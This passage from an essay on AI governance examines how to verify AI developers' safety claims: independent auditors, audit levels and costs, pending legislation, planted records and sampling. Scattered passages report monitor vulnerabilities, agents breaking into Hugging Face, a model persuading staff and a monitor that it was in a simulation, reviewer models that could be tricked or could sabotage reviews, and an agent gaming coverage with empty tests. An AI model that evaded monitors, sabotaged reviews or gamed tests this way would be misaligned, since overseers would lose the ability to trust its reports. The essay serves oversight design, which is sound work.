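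AI companies' monitoring systems can face similar tests. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's ordinary records might never have revealed because a monitor raises no alert when it misses something.

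Planted records test only for failures somebody has already imagined, and reviewers may learn to spot the fakes. Basing the plants on real incidents helps, as does having an outsider write them and change them often. Even so, a 95% catch rate on planted records is an upper estimate of the catch rate for new kinds of failure.

### A verifier with a name, a budget and something to lose

Appointing one party to check avoids the volunteer's dilemma, but it can fail if the issuer chooses and pays the verifier. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved some plants to a different system. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some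 of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal of January 2026 is the most detailed plan for bringing outside auditors into AI companies. It applies to developers of *frontier AI*, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. The risks they would examine include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

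Under the proposal, auditors assess the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, a company might have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and more powerful tools. The company might also loosen a filter the week after the audit, so the proposal combines occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and an audit's conclusion lapses when the facts behind it change.

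It sets out four levels of assurance, with very rough costs.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, faults in unsampled systems |
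| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, and to major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies, but judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The costs look small for companies of this size. A shortage of assessors may be a bigger constraint, since they estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI.

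Auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored computers to protect its secrets. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that some of this access is negotiable. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of a target model it could see and how many queries it could make. Extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model when auditors measured bias, but access was decisive for catching a developer that swapped in false answers. Because these were simulations, mostly on small models, they can guide decisions about which kinds of access to argue about but not about how much to demand.

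To keep auditors independent, the proposal bars lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, calls for waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues admit that this isn't enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy as other possible payers, but don't choose among them because there is little evidence on how well each would work. The Gujarat experiment provides some support for the regulator-run fund.

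Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it can also deter them from examining the riskiest systems. An auditor is tiny compared with an AI company, and a lawsuit after a disaster could cost it far more than it earns in fees, so it might decline the work. The proposal would legally protect auditors who follow good practice. An auditor that skipped a standard check, as EY did with a bank confirmation, would still be liable, but one that did the work and missed something subtle would not. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

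The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, includes some of these arrangements. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 says it would require yearly independent audits of large developers and continuing assessment of the very largest by licensed verification organisations. PolicyRisk, which also tracks legislation, adds that the verifiers would face conflict-of-interest rules and that a federal watchdog would monitor whether there were enough of them.

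The threat of losing their licence has to be the main thing keeping verifiers honest, and that threat is credible only if somebody checks their work. Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers honest. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But a developer would also like a lenient verifier for its speed and price.

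Where no law requires outside review, the company decides who reviews its systems and what they can examine. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. Goyal and colleagues note that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

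### Receipts and published rates

A buyer who reads that "external experts tested the model" can't tell what the experts tested. A useful record of the testing would name the verifier, the exact version, the test, the result, the date and anything the verifier could not examine. METR's public list comes fairly close. In the autumn of 2026, METR posted separate reviews of the misalignment and automated AI research sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers can see who reviewed those two sections and ask whether anyone reviewed the others.

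Verifiers could also publish their verification rates, as Estonia does for internet votes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that lists each company's policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

The evidence that publication changes behaviour is weaker than people often assume. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found the same fall in nearby counties that had changed nothing. A large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced explained much of the apparent improvement. Receipts for AI audits are likely to matter most when an insurer or a procurement office has to act on them.

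A firm can also game a published review rate by opening every log, reading none and reporting 100%. This no longer works if the firm must also publish the percentage of planted records it caught, provided someone else plants them.

### Cheaper evidence, and AI that reads it

In the inspection game, cheating falls when checks take less effort, but the real-world evidence is less direct. Cloudflare's customers ignored alerts that were mostly noise, and Sigstore made signatures much easier to create without making verification common. Making checks easier seems to help most when a program does them by default.

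For AI, a first step is to make documents that software can compare. Wasi and colleagues propose a "nutrition label", a structured file with a version number and fixed fields, including at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups. A hospital's purchasing software could then reject a label with an empty field, though it couldn't verify the numbers.

AI agents can read material that people don't have time to read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system could screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents for forbidden work. It would report only violations, so human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the right review ran every time, that nobody could trick the reviewing model, and that the model wasn't sabotaging the review.

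Several AI reviewers may share the same blind spot. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad records independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of bad records fool every reviewer and the remaining misses are independent, all three miss about 5%, fifty times as many, even though each reviewer still misses 10%. Knight and Leveson (1986) found this pattern in ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, they ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

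People and AI reviewers can also make the same mistake. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic's staff and one of its monitors both accepted the attacking model's claim that it was in a simulation. A second company's model might not have helped if it had read the same words. It would be better to vary the evidence as well, for example by showing one reviewer the agent's actions without its reasoning. People can then read a random sample of what the AI reviewers approved.

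### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent to a state's public hospitals through a cloud host. This case is invented, along with all its numbers. The developer's system card makes three claims:

- The model refuses 94% of harmful requests.
- It gives no dangerous help with biological weapons.
- In 200,000 test runs, the agent never went beyond the systems it had permission to use.

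The developer signs the card and the log of every run.

The host numbers each run as it starts, so it knows how many logs should exist. When testing ends, the developer publishes one root hash covering all the logs. The auditor waits until the hash is published before drawing the random numbers that decide which logs to read. A state regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a levy on developers.

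| Check | Who does it | How much | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, file hashes and number of logs | The host's software | Every release | The host doesn't run the model; the developer can correct the fault and resubmit |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The auditor | 1,000 new requests | The developer has ten days to explain the gap or withdraw the claim |
| Help with weapons | Cleared specialists at the developer's offices | A third of the tests, chosen by the specialists | The regulator blocks the sale until the developer fixes the problem |
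| Test-run logs | The auditor | Every log that a scan flags, plus about 4,200 at random | The host stops new deployments |
| The reviewers' attention | The regulator | 100 planted bad logs | If reviewers catch fewer than 70, another firm repeats the work at the auditor's expense |

The auditor's refusal score can differ slightly from the developer's 94%. If the developer also used 1,000 requests of the same kind, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about two percentage points only 5% of the time. A score of 93% is therefore fine, but 88% needs an explanation.

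The auditor wants to read enough logs to have a 95% chance of noticing a problem if 200 of the 200,000 runs (0.1%) broke the rules. Reviewers who missed nothing would need to read 2,995 logs. But in a trial batch, the reviewers caught 80 of the 100 logs the regulator had planted, which raises the number to 3,744. The true catch rate could easily be as low as 71%, so the auditor reads about 4,200 logs, which takes 700 hours at ten minutes each. The regulator adds the planted logs to the reviewers' queue after the signature check, so the developer's signed record stays intact. The regulator also sends the host a model with one altered weight to see whether the host refuses it.

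Suppose the sample includes one run in which the agent opened a payroll database, so the claim that this never happened now looks false. The host stops new deployments, hospitals keep using the previous version, and the auditor searches all 200,000 logs for similar behaviour. The developer says the database was part of the test, and an arbitrator has five days to decide. If the developer is right, the refusal was wrong and the hospitals get the new version a few days late. The auditor then publishes a receipt with all the numbers above, including the 20 planted logs its reviewers missed, and states that nobody checked the training data.

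Even this fairly strict regime would miss things. If only 20 of the runs had broken the rules, the random sample would have less than a 30% chance of revealing any of them. Runs on another company's servers would never have received a number.

### Power, secrecy and exact checks of the wrong thing

A gatekeeper that can refuse bad products may also refuse others for bad reasons. In June 2026, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market through export controls. It let them back after working with the company on security, which may well have been a good outcome. But the government has kept its framework for evaluating models private, so outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to everyone. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook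 private*, Nolan (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Those who check AI evidence can also come under political pressure. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that officials at the department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

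Browser makers hold similar power over websites, but their rules are public and there are several of them. An AI gatekeeper could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals. Having several gatekeepers would be harder, because developers would go to the most lenient one unless all gatekeepers had to apply the same minimum standard.

Companies have real secrets to protect, and those secrets often bear on risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that outside evaluators should have editorial independence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private talks they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows one such compromise. Companies could withdraw at any point and redact non-public information about themselves, but they couldn't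 veto the final text. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

Secure enclaves solve part of this problem. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that can run a test while hiding data from the machine's owner. But *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an enclave normally protects one user from the cloud provider, whereas here it has to protect two users from each other. The developer wants to hide the code that runs its model and the evaluator wants to hide its grading code, so neither can inspect everything the machine will run. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

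Finally, a check can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Some of New York's bias audits calculated correct ratios from random numbers. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, an agent could reach 80% coverage by writing tests that run the code without examining the results. The tests would pass, every signature would verify and the hub would release the code. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Larger samples don't solve this problem, because they only make the measurement of the wrong property more precise.

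Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit as they learn more. This makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test, but it also makes audits harder to compare. A host's software can apply a fixed rule to every release, but judging whether the rule still measures anything useful takes an expert, and there are few experts.
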